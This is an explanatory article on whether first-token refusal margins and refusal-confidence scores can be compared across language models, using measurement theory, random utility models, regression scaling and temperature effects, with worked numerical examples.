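# Can refusal margins and refusal confidence be compared across language models?

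## What is a refusal margin, and what is it used to claim?

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train it first to predict text in general and then to behave as an assistant, which includes refusing requests for help with, say, a bomb or a phishing campaign. Much of that later training affects the start of a reply. Before writing anything, the model scores every possible opening, including "Sorry" and "Sure". The refusal margin is the score for a refusing opening minus the score for a helpful one.

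A refusal margin takes little compute to obtain because the model doesn't have to finish a reply. It is also finer-grained than a refusal rate, which records only whether a model refused. Researchers have used it to track how safety training changes a model. It can also be used to rank different models by alignment strength, meaning how firmly a model holds to refusing harmful requests. A model with a margin of 12 would rank as more strongly aligned than one with a margin of 2. Nobody observes alignment strength directly, so the ranking is only as reliable as the link between alignment strength and the margin.

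### From scores to odds

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, commonly tens or hundreds of thousands. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop in which the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program picks one and adds it to the text for the next round.

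The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary. Writing z(a) for the logit of token a:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / (sum of exp(z) over every token in the vocabulary)

The denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out when one token's probability is divided by another's:

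p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b))

The natural logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds of a against b, is therefore z(a) − z(b). This holds at temperature 1, which means nothing rescales the logits before softmax. A margin of 2 gives odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, for the refusing token. A margin of 0 gives even odds, and a margin of −2 gives about 7.4 to 1 against it. Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a margin of 5 gives roughly 148 to 1 and a margin of 10 roughly 22,000 to 1.

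Comparing the probabilities of two candidate tokens is a standard way to get an answer from a language model, and it isn't specific to safety. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence's sentiment by giving the model the sentence and a phrase like "the sentiment is", then checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. That prompt makes other kinds of answer unlikely. A reply to a harmful request, however, can begin in dozens of ways, so a refusal margin needs a rule for deciding which tokens count.

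### The margin at the first token

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, use two lists. They gave models harmful and benign queries, collected the tokens that opened the replies, and settled on 24 entries for refusal ("Sorry", "cannot", "Unfortunately", "No" and "unethical" are among them) and eight for compliance, such as "Certainly", "Sure" and "Here". At the first token of the reply,

refusal margin = highest logit on the refusal list − highest logit on the compliance list

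A positive value favours refusal. Only the front-runner on each list matters.

Some invented numbers show what this does and doesn't measure. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a logit of 14, "cannot" 11, "Sure" 12 and "Here" 10. The margin is 14 − 12 = 2. If those four tokens were the whole vocabulary, the two refusing ones would hold 87% of the probability. Now add a fifth token, "I", with a logit of 15. The margin is still 2, because "I" is on neither list, but "I" takes 69% of the probability and the refusing tokens keep only 27%. Odds of 7.4 to 1 are odds between two particular tokens, and they don't fix the chance that the model refuses. ("I" opens plenty of refusals, so another evaluator might well list it, which would raise the margin to 3.)

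The first token is worth examining because it often indicates a refusal. In the safety-trained models that Li and Liu examined, the most probable first token was on a refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of harmful requests, depending on the model. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with a longer phrase before the refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but".

### Other numbers with similar names

Papers compute the margin in several ways. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) exponentiate the logits on each list, add them up, take the logarithm of each sum and subtract, so every listed token contributes. The result is the log-odds of the two lists' total probabilities. For the invented logits, this is 1.92 instead of 2, or odds of about 6.8 to 1. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) aggregates over ten tokens so that one volatile token cannot swing the score. *Steering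 to Say No* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, drops the compliance list and compares the refusal tokens with every other token in the vocabulary. With the five invented tokens, and "I" still unlisted, that gives about −1, which indicates a lean away from refusal, although the same logits gave a lean towards it when the margin was 1.92.

A margin can also cover more than one token. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a complete refusal with a complete helpful answer to the same prompt and subtracts the log-probability of the helpful answer from that of the refusal. Models tend to wrongly refuse the prompts used in that paper, so a smaller margin is better.

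Refusal confidence is a different quantity, the probability that a model assigns to refusing. The simplest version adds up the probabilities of the refusal tokens at the first position of the response. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses this sum to detect toxic prompts, and reports that it can be quite low in absolute terms but still differ hugely between toxic and benign prompts. A low probability in one model may therefore be as informative as a high one in another, provided that each is compared with the same model's probabilities on other prompts.

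*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of whole phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able". This sum favours short phrases, because a phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out this bias and proposes taking the best-scoring phrase and dividing its log-probability by its length in tokens.

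*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures how well one such score predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will refuse. The score is the log-probability that the reply opens with "I can't", which begins about 88% of the model's refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled prompts. On a balanced sample, the score had an AUROC of 0.764, which means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore a real but fairly loose predictor of refusal, and the result covers only one model and one opening phrase.

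Two more quantities are called "confidence" or "refusal score" but don't use the first token's logits. One is the confidence that a model states in words. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse a request and how sure they were on a scale of 1 to 5, then gave them the same request in a fresh context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%, largely because Llama predicted refusals that did not happen. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.216 for Llama, so a "5" from one of these models does not indicate the same accuracy as a "5" from another.

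The other is the label assigned by an external classifier, a second program that reads the finished reply. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used a language model to sort replies into six kinds, including refusal, compliance, requests for clarification and limited safe help. A classifier can be applied to any model whose replies are available, even if its logits are not. Classifiers make errors, though. A human rater who checked 105 of the replies agreed with the final labels on 72, and most of the disagreement was over what counted as safe help.

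### Before and after safety training

Li and Liu provide the clearest result for the margin itself. They tested three small models, each in a base version (before assistant and safety training) and an aligned version (after it), on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a widely used test set. They used the same chat formatting for both versions. The odds below are converted from the medians.

| Model | Median margin before | Median margin after | Mean shift |
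|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 (45 to 1 for complying) | +1.5 (4.5 to 1 for refusing) | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 (2.2 to 1 for refusing) | +12.7 (about 330,000 to 1) | +11.4 |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 (11 to 1 for refusing) | +14.8 (about 2.7 million to 1) | +11.6 |

The margin widened on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that training pushed each model towards refusing openings, because each prompt is scored before and after training with the same vocabulary, lists and formatting. If the refusal list omits one of a model's common openings, or if "No" scores high in that model for reasons unrelated to refusal, the distortion affects both scores and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It doesn't cancel perfectly. Training may change which refusing phrase a model uses most, and a base model may handle the chat format poorly,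 in which case part of the shift comes from learning to answer as an assistant at all. But a mean shift of 5 logits or more, in the same direction on nearly every prompt and in three separate model families, is hard to attribute to either effect.

No such cancellation occurs between models. The medians for Qwen and Gemma were 6.2 logits apart before any safety training. Base Gemma's margin (+2.4) is larger than Qwen's after training (+1.5), so comparing margins directly would rank a model without refusal training as more strongly aligned than one with it. Li and Liu advise reading the gap within one model and warn against naive comparison across tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. A second set of their measurements, with different tokens and model sizes, puts Qwen above Llama, the reverse of the order in the table.

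### Three claims inside "more strongly aligned"

People do draw conclusions about alignment from numbers of this kind. *Safety Instincts* (2025) finds that models spread their probability over fewer tokens when they refuse than when they comply with something harmful, and takes this as a sign that they have internalised confident safety patterns. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) works from attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an adversarial test obtained a harmful reply. It ranks thirteen model families by how low that rate is and puts GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma3 at the top for safety alignment. These are very different measurements for much the same word. Someone who says that model A is more strongly aligned than model B could mean any of the following:

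- A refuses more often than B.
- A is better than B at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.
- A's refusals are harder to overturn than B's.

A model's refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that it refuses, and a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate. If a model always emits its highest-scoring token, and that token is on one of the two lists, only the sign of the margin determines whether the response opens with a refusal. Margins of 2 and 12 both produce a refusal opening. The refusal rate therefore depends on how many prompts have margins below zero. A median doesn't show that, so a model with a median of 12 could refuse no more often than a model with a median of 4.

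Separating harmful from harmless requests needs both kinds of request in the test. Gupta and Tanwisuth borrow their method from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to tell good perception apart from a readiness to say "yes". Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless ones that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

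d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better separation of harmful from harmless requests, and a lower c means a greater general willingness to refuse. In an invented example, model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and 5%. Model A would score higher on a test that used only harmful requests, but its d′ is about 1.9, against 2.7 for B. Much of A's lead on harmful requests comes from its greater general willingness to refuse, with c at −0.7 against +0.3 for B.

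In real models, too, c can change without a clear change in d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models under varied system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Average c was 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower under the refusal-first prompts in all 13 models. More detailed instructions, with a default for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from noise. The models became more willing to refuse without becoming reliably better at telling which requests they should refuse. Models also differed greatly on both measures, but three of them answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and d′ depends on which requests are in the test.

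This limits what the 520 AdvBench prompts can establish, because all of them are harmful. Li and Liu do plot refusal logits for two larger models on harmful and neutral prompts, and the harmful prompts score higher. But ranking models on separation would require margins on both kinds of prompt for every model.

Recognising harm and acting on it are also distinct inside the network. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their trained counterparts. They fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal signals to see how easily harmful prompts could be told from harmless ones, and found no systematic improvement after training. The base models already contained the information needed to tell them apart. But in all 18 pairs, training increased how much more the MLP layers, one type of component, pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. So a larger margin on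 harmful requests may well come with better-targeted refusals, but it is weak evidence that the model has become better at recognising harm.

How hard a refusal is to overturn depends on both the starting margin and how far it falls when someone rewords the request or adds text around it. A margin measured once, on the unaltered request, gives only the starting point. A model that starts at 12 and drops by 15 under a given rewording ends up favouring compliance, while one that starts at 4 and drops by 1 still favours refusal.

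## What kind of scale is a logit margin?

Saying that one model's margin exceeds another's, or is twice as large, assumes that both numbers use the same unit and the same zero. Two lengths in centimetres meet this condition, but temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit don't, which is why 20 degrees Celsius is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit even though 20 is the smaller number. In the mid-twentieth century, measurement theorists worked out which comparisons are valid for each kind of number, and their rules answer part of the question about margins.

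### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. After seven years of argument, its members were about as far apart as when they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that they were really disagreeing about the word "measurement", which covers several different things. Stevens sorted scales by what one can do to the numbers and still have them serve their purpose:

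| Scale | Example | Permitted change to the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any relabelling that keeps different things distinct |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Anything that preserves the order |
| Interval | Celsius temperatures, calendar dates | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant |
| Ratio | Length, weight | Multiply by a positive constant |

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, so a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't "twice as warm" as a day at 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50. Ratios of differences can still be meaningful, and a refusal margin is a difference. One calendar date can't be double another, but Stevens points out that one period of time, which is the difference between two dates, can be.

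Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the idea into a test for individual statements. A numerical statement is meaningful, in their sense, if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. A statement that is false on every version of the scale therefore passes. They apply the test to temperatures. "The average maximum in January exceeded the average maximum in February" passes. "The maximums on Monday and Tuesday add up to more than Wednesday's" fails, because it is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2 but becomes false if every reading is lowered by one degree, since 0 + 1 is not more than 1. Both statements involve addition, so a rule against adding temperatures would wrongly exclude the first, and the test has to be applied to the whole statement.

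### Subtraction removes the arbitrary zero

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula by exp(c). The factor cancels, so every probability stays the same. The zero point of the logits is therefore arbitrary as far as the model's output is concerned. Suppes and Zinnes use the name "difference scale" for numbers like these, which are unique except for an added constant.

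In the invented example from earlier, the logits are 14 for "Sorry" and 12 for "Sure". Subtracting 13 from every logit changes these to 1 and −1 but doesn't change the model's behavior. The statement "the logit of 'Sorry' is above 10" is no longer true, but the margin is still 2. A margin also stays the same if it compares the highest logit on each list, or the logarithm of each list's summed exponentials, because both values shift by the same constant, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

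The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Logits come from multiplying the model's final internal state by a matrix with one row per token. Adding the same vector to every row would shift all the logits on a prompt by the same amount, which would depend on the prompt, without changing any probability. A higher refusal logit on one prompt than on another is therefore poor evidence of anything until we subtract a compliance logit on each prompt.

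After the subtraction, a margin of zero means even odds, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Switching to logarithms in base 2 or base 10 would multiply every margin for every model by the same number, just as switching from inches to centimetres does with lengths. So the margin, read as the log-odds of one set of tokens against another at temperature 1, is on a ratio scale.

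Both statements then pass the test. If A's margin is 12 and B's is 6, A's margin is larger than B's and is twice B's in any logarithm base. But doubling the margin squares the odds, so A's odds are about 163,000 to 1 while B's are about 403 to 1. If the two tokens were the only options, A would open with the refusing one 99.9994% of the time and B 99.75% of the time, so A would not be refusing twice as much.

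### The unknown unit of preference

People who rank models by margin usually want to compare alignment strength, which is hidden, so they need a way to link it to the margin. Economists have long used the random utility model to make this kind of link. In this model, a person assigns each option a utility (a number for how much they favour it), random noise is added to each utility, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a particular distribution, the probability of picking each option is given exactly by the softmax formula.

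Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply this to language models that must answer with a single token. They write the logit of option i on prompt x as

logit(i) = κ × V(i) + ζ(x)

where V is the utility of the option, ζ is a shift that applies to every token on that prompt, and κ (kappa) is a positive number that converts utility into logits. The shift cancels, as before. For a refusal margin, the same form gives

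margin = κ × [V(refuse) − V(comply)]

Nobody observes κ directly. Buchanan and Foster assume that it is constant across prompts for a given model, but there is no reason for two models to share it. If A has a margin of 12 and a κ of 3, its utility difference is 4. If B has a margin of 6 and a κ of 1, its utility difference is 6, and B favours refusal more strongly despite having half the margin. (Sampling temperature acts as a further divisor, so someone who sees only a model's choices and doesn't know the temperature can't separate the two.)

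Since κ is unknown for each model, the permitted changes now include multiplying all of A's margins by one positive number and all of B's by another. The test gives different answers depending on what the margin is supposed to measure:

| Statement | As log-odds of tokens | As strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| A's margin on this prompt is positive | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| A's margin exceeds B's, both positive | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
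| A's margin is twice B's | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
| A's margin on one prompt is twice its margin on another | Meaningful | Meaningful if κ is the same on both prompts |

Even the right-hand column relies on an optimistic assumption, that the margin is strictly proportional to the hidden strength. If strength only rises with the margin, along a curve that differs between models, the last statement does not hold either.

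Buchanan and Foster have estimated how much κ varies. They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each with a stated expected return and risk. They read the logits for seven models with downloadable weights and worked mainly from repeated choices for five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They assumed that utility is expected return minus a penalty for risk, so utility is measured in percentage points of return. κ is then the increase in logits for each extra point.

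The estimates run from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, a nearly fortyfold range. If one portfolio is better than another by five points of utility, Llama would choose it at odds of about 1.2 to 1 and Gemma at about 1,650 to 1. Both models rank the portfolios in the same order, and the utility difference is by assumption the same, but the logit gaps are 0.2 for Llama and 7.4 for Gemma.

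Gemma's larger gap could reflect a stronger preference for returns than Llama's, rather than a different unit, and nothing in the data rules this out. Buchanan and Foster say that κ and strength of preference can't be separated within a single menu of two options, so a large gap could come from either. They get separate numbers only by stipulating that a percentage point of return is worth one unit of utility to every model. Refusal margins are harder to compare than financial ones because harmful requests have no agreed unit like the percentage point.

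Developers can also change κ deliberately through training. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk, but with target κ values of 1, 2 and 4, and measured 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. All three copies still chose the better portfolio whenever one was better on both return and risk. So, at least in this narrow setting, a developer could quadruple a model's logit gaps while aiming at the same preferences. It is unknown whether ordinary safety training enlarges refusal margins in a similar way, but we can't rule it out by observing a larger margin.

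κ also varies somewhat within a model. Rewording the instructions changed it from 0.311 to 0.186 for Qwen 3 8B and from 0.039 to 0.020 for Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemma 4 stayed between 1.16 and 1.48. Letting four of the models reason before choosing raised κ in all four, by under 5% for Gemma 2 9B and almost fivefold for Llama. These shifts are small compared with the forty-fold range between models, but a factor of two is enough to change the result of many comparisons.

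### Stable order, unstable strength

The same experiments give a reason to trust the direction of a model's preference more than its size. Buchanan and Foster checked whether the models' choices were consistent in the way a utility function requires. Every model preferred a portfolio that offered more return for less risk. When a model ranked one portfolio over a second and the second over a third, it nearly always ranked the first over the third, with scores from 0.857 to 1.000, where 1 is perfect.

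The models did much worse when a menu gained a third portfolio inferior to both of the others. Adding such an option should not change the odds between the original two, but it did in every model, with scores ranging from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of preference is relatively stable but its intensity is not, and that this instability affects choices only when a model is close to indifferent.

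That last condition matters for refusals. In the seven open models, an option's position on the menu never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better. It decided 14% of choices when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were equally good by the model's own estimated utility. By analogy, the sign of a refusal margin should be reliable when the margin is far from zero and much less reliable on borderline requests, though nobody ran this experiment on refusals.

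The scores for irrelevant options also need careful handling, because each score depends on how far the logit gap moved. A model with a large κ therefore loses more points for the same change in utility. The average scores imply that Gemma's gap moved by about 2.7 logits and Llama's by 0.16. Dividing by each model's κ gives shifts of roughly 1.8 points of return for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama. These figures are rough because the scores are averages over many menus. Llama looks steadier than Gemma in logits but less steady in utility. All twelve models fell short of a perfect score, so the finding that intensity is unstable still holds, but the models' ranking on it may not.

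### The same problem in regression

Sociologists faced the problem of an unknown unit decades earlier. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) uses logistic regression to predict promotion among 301 male and 177 female biochemists who were assistant professors at American universities. The regression estimates how much each factor adds to the log-odds of promotion. The coefficient on years in the job was 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women. The coefficient on published articles was 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women, so one more article raised a man's odds of promotion in a given year by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%. These article coefficients seem to show that women got about half as much credit as men for each article.

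Allison shows that this needn't follow. Suppose each scientist has an unseen propensity for promotion, which depends on articles, years and so on plus a random part, and that promotion comes when the propensity passes a threshold. Let α be the true effect of a factor on the propensity and σ the spread of the random part. The regression can't recover α. It estimates

coefficient = α / σ

If women's careers varied more for reasons missing from the data, their σ would be larger and all their coefficients would shrink, even if an article raised a woman's propensity exactly as much as a man's. In the formula for margins, κ is the scale factor, as 1/σ is here.

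The numbers fit this account fairly well. When Allison let σ differ between the sexes and kept every α the same, the estimated spread was 26% smaller for men than for women. Reducing the men's coefficient on years by 26% gives 1.41, the women's figure. The same reduction takes the men's articles coefficient only from 0.074 to 0.055, so some of that gap remains, but a test did not reject the hypothesis that all the true effects were equal (p = 0.13). With samples of this size, that is weak support for equality, but it does show that the original coefficients couldn't establish a difference.

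Allison had to estimate biochemists' log-odds of promotion from a limited number of promotions, whereas a researcher with a model's weights can read its logits exactly. But exact readings don't supply the unit needed to compare models, just as precise readings from a thermometer with no marked scale can't be compared with those from another.

### Does the hidden variable matter?

Allison's warning led many sociologists to stop trusting any comparison of log-odds between groups. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, think this was an overreaction. They accept the mathematics but argue that whether the comparison is valid depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is about promotion itself, which either happened or didn't, a coefficient describes the odds of promotion, and those odds mean the same thing for men and women. The problem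 arises only if the question is about the unseen propensity. Comparing coefficients is then like comparing lengths measured in inches for one group and centimetres for the other.

They illustrate this with two invented trials. In group A, a treatment raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, multiplying the odds by 6. In group B, it raises the rate from 50% to 80%, multiplying the odds by 4. The treatment had a larger effect on success in A. Doubts about hidden variables can undermine only the further claim that it had a larger effect on some continuous quantity underlying success.

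Kuha and Mills quote the statistician Joseph Berkson, who made the point in 1951 about experiments with poisons. Colleagues who fitted curves to animals' death rates talked about the spread of the animals' "tolerances". Berkson replied that anyone who believed in tolerances should say what they consist of, so that independent experiments could look for them. Otherwise, he said, his colleagues might be measuring "something that in fact does not exist at all".

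Refusal margins can be compared between models as the odds of a defined event, which is that a model opens with a listed refusing token instead of a listed complying one, on stated prompts and at a stated temperature. Alignment strength is a tolerance in Berkson's sense, a hidden property that is supposed to explain whether a model refuses or complies. A difference in margins doesn't establish a difference in alignment strength, even when both margins are exact.

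A small difference in κ can make the two readings disagree. Li and Liu measured median margins of 14.8 for gemma-2-2b and 12.7 for Llama-3.2-1B after safety training. Read as odds, Gemma's median is about eight times Llama's. But if Gemma's κ is just 17% larger than Llama's, the two medians represent the same strength of preference. In the portfolio experiments, the κ of Gemma 2 9B was more than six times that of Llama 3.1 8B. Those models are larger and were doing a different task, so we can't assume the same ratio for refusals. Still, treating Gemma's lead as a difference in strength assumes that its κ exceeds Llama's by less than 17%, if at all, and the margins provide no evidence for that.

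One could define "alignment strength" as the margin itself, with κ set to 1 for every model. Comparisons would then be valid, but "A is more strongly aligned than B" would mean only that A has higher odds of opening with one group of words rather than another. It would not be a basis for predicting how either model behaves later in the reply or under pressure.

A more serious remedy, proposed by Allison, is to assume that at least one factor has the same true effect in both groups and use it to convert between their units. For language models, the equivalent is to rescale margins using reference prompts. Kuha and Mills object that this only moves the unverifiable assumption to another part of the model, unless there is good reason to believe the factor's effect really is the same. They prefer to collect several imperfect indicators of the hidden property. This requires at least three indicators,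 with at least two related to the property in the same way in both groups, and a first-token margin provides only one.

### Counting signs or averaging margins

If the sign of a margin survives an unknown κ and the size doesn't, an obvious response is to count signs. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, works out what that involves. (This is a different Li from the co-author of *Logit-Gap Steering*.) The setting is a collection of prompts, each with one response that some reference, such as a panel of people, prefers and one that it rejects. A model scores both responses, and the margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Li compares two ways of summarising the results:

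- the share of pairs on which the margin is positive, so that the model agrees with the reference
- the mean margin over all pairs

The share depends only on order, so multiplying a model's margins by 10 leaves its share unchanged but multiplies its mean by 10. Li notes that comparisons between pairs can reveal the order of a hidden quality but not its zero point or scale.

The mean refusal margin and the share of prompts with a positive margin can rank two models differently. Suppose model A has a margin of +3 on 90 harmful prompts and −20 on the other 10, while model B has +10 on 60 of the prompts and −2 on the other 40. B has the higher mean, 5.2 compared with 0.7, but A favours a refusing opening on 90% of the prompts and B on 60%.

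Li's own data include a milder example. Eight Qwen2.5 models scored 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, by average log-probability per token. The 3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions agreed with the reference on 72.3% of pairs and the 7-billion-parameter base model on 72.6%, a tie within the margin of error. But the smaller model had a higher mean margin, 0.267 compared with 0.201, and the error ranges don't overlap, even though both models come from the same family.

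Instruction training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's mean margin by 62%, from 0.165, but its agreement by only three percentage points. Li takes the larger means as a sign that such training widens the gap in favour of preferred responses, as well as correcting some rankings. The training may also have spread out the model's scores in general. That alone couldn't have raised the agreement, so the training must have reordered some responses, but we can't tell from the mean how much of its increase came from reordering.

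The share is also easier to estimate. Li uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. To be within ε of the true share with 95% probability, it is enough to have

K = ln(40) / (2ε²)

independent pairs. That is 185 for an error of 0.10, 738 for 0.05 and 4,612 for 0.02. The 520 prompts of AdvBench would give an error of about 0.06, if they were an independent sample of harmful requests. The bound is cautious: at 5,120 pairs it allows an error of 0.019, and resampling Li's data gave 0.012 to 0.013.

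For a mean margin, the required number of prompts is multiplied by the square of the range of possible margins. If refusal margins run from −10 to +20, the formula gives about 6,600 prompts to estimate the mean within half a logit. A model with a larger κ has a wider range of margins, so it needs more prompts for the same precision in logits.

Even that assumes the range is known. Li warns that margins built from log-probabilities can be heavy-tailed, so a few extreme values can dominate the average. Rare tokens, very unlikely sequences and differences in length can all produce such values. Li suggests capping them, using averages that resist outliers, or publishing the whole distribution. Medians, which Li and Liu report, also resist outliers, but they still depend on the unit. Multiplying all of a model's margins by the same positive number leaves the same prompt in the middle, as Stevens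 observed of medians in general, but it also multiplies the median margin by that number.

Counting signs discards the size of each margin, so a margin of 0.1 counts as much as one of 15, and near misses can't be identified. The result also depends on which prompts are counted. In Li's data, the models tended to agree with the reference most on pairs about code and less on adversarial, refusal and safety-related pairs, so the best model's overall score of 77% is not an estimate of how it handles refusals.

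## What do temperature and calibration do to the comparison?

Software that runs a language model usually has a setting called temperature, T. The software divides every logit by T before applying softmax:

p(a) = exp(z(a) / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over every token in the vocabulary)

The denominator is again the same for every token, so for a refusing token a and a complying token b with margin m = z(a) − z(b),

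p(a) / p(b) = exp(m / T)

The log-odds at temperature T are therefore m/T. A margin of 2 gives odds of 7.4 to 1 at T = 1, about 55 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 2.7 to 1 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the odds in favour of the leading token grow without limit. Software treats a setting of 0 as greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. No positive temperature changes the sign of the margin. According to *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), temperature can flatten or sharpen a model's existing preferences but can't move probability to outputs the model ranks low.

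The rule is exact for a difference between two logits, such as the margin between the highest-scoring tokens on the two lists, but only approximate for margins that sum over all the tokens on each list. The invented logits from earlier (14 and 11 for refusing, 12 and 10 for complying) gave a summed margin of 1.92. At T = 2, the log-odds of the two lists are 0.89, a little less than half of 1.92.

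### Two models that differ only in scale

Suppose models A and B have only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". On some harmful request, A gives them logits of 1 and −1. B's logits are three times A's on every prompt, so it gives them 3 and −3.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 6 |
| Refusal probability at T = 1 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Refusal probability at T = 3 | 0.661 | 0.881 |
| Greedy choice | "Sorry" | "Sorry" |

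Under greedy decoding, A and B make the same choice on every prompt. If B runs at T = 3 and A at T = 1, their probabilities also match on every prompt. Anyone who can set B's temperature can make it behave like A, so B's larger margin can't show that training made it more strongly disposed to refuse. Temperature plays the same role here as the unknown scale factor κ, but an operator can change it.

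In this example, B's larger margin does not make its refusals harder to overturn. Suppose that some added text lowers A's margin by 3, from 2 to −1. The same text lowers B's margin by 9, from 6 to −3, because B's logits are three times A's on the edited prompt as well. Under greedy decoding, both models now comply. At T = 1, A would still open with "Sorry" 27% of the time and B only 5%.

B is also no better than A at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Both models rank any set of prompts in the same order by refusal margin, so any cut-off for one has an equivalent for the other. An evaluator who only counts sampled replies could easily miss this. If every harmful prompt has a margin of 2 in model A and every harmless one a margin of −2, the measured d′ at T = 1 is about 2.4 for A and 5.6 for B, but running B at T = 3 removes the difference.

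For this prompt, B opens with a refusal more often than A at T = 1, so the claim that B refuses more often is correct if it states the temperature. But B doesn't necessarily refuse more over a whole test set, because a larger scale moves each prompt's refusal probability closer to 0 or 1, whichever is already nearer. For example, if A's margin is 2 on 40 prompts out of 100 and −2 on the other 60, A refuses 42% of the time and B 40%.

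Real models aren't exact multiples of each other, so a wide margin may well reflect more than scale, but the margin alone isn't enough to determine how much more.

### What sets the size of the logits

Pretraining and much of the later training use a loss called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. With two tokens, and refusal as the correct answer, the loss is

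ln(1 + exp(−m))

The cross-entropy loss on a training example that ends in a refusal is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.127 at a margin m of 2 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. If every training example of some kind of request ends in a refusal, a larger margin always lowers the loss. If only a share q of the examples do, the best margin is finite, at ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 2 for q = 0.881. The size of a margin therefore depends partly on the share of training examples that end in a refusal and partly on how long training continued.

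The choice of training loss can greatly change the scale of a model's logits while barely changing its accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, trained small image classifiers of about 2.1 million parameters to sort pictures into ten classes, ten times with cross-entropy and ten times with squared error, which penalises the distance between the outputs and a fixed target. Accuracy was 78.5% with cross-entropy and 79.0% with squared error. The overall size of the logits (their norm) was 11.52 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error, a ratio of about 15. The average logit margin was 2.69 against 0.49, a ratio of 5.5. The margin ratio is more relevant here because the norm also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the logits. These networks are tiny and don't process language, so the numbers don't carry over to language models.

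Cacioli then divided the cross-entropy models' logits by about 15 to match the scale of the other models' logits. This can't change which class ranks highest, but it lowered the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.841 to 0.789. The confidence score was the gap between the two highest class probabilities. That gap depends on all ten logits, so rescaling them can change how the examples rank by confidence.

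Temperature can also reverse which of two prompts has the higher refusal confidence when confidence is measured as a share of the whole vocabulary. Suppose the refusing token has one rival on the first prompt, one logit below it, and ten rivals on the second, each four logits below it. At T = 1 the refusal probabilities are 0.73 and 0.85, so the second refusal seems more confident. At T = 3 they are 0.58 and 0.28, so the first does. The margin over the best rival is 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, and temperature never reverses that order.

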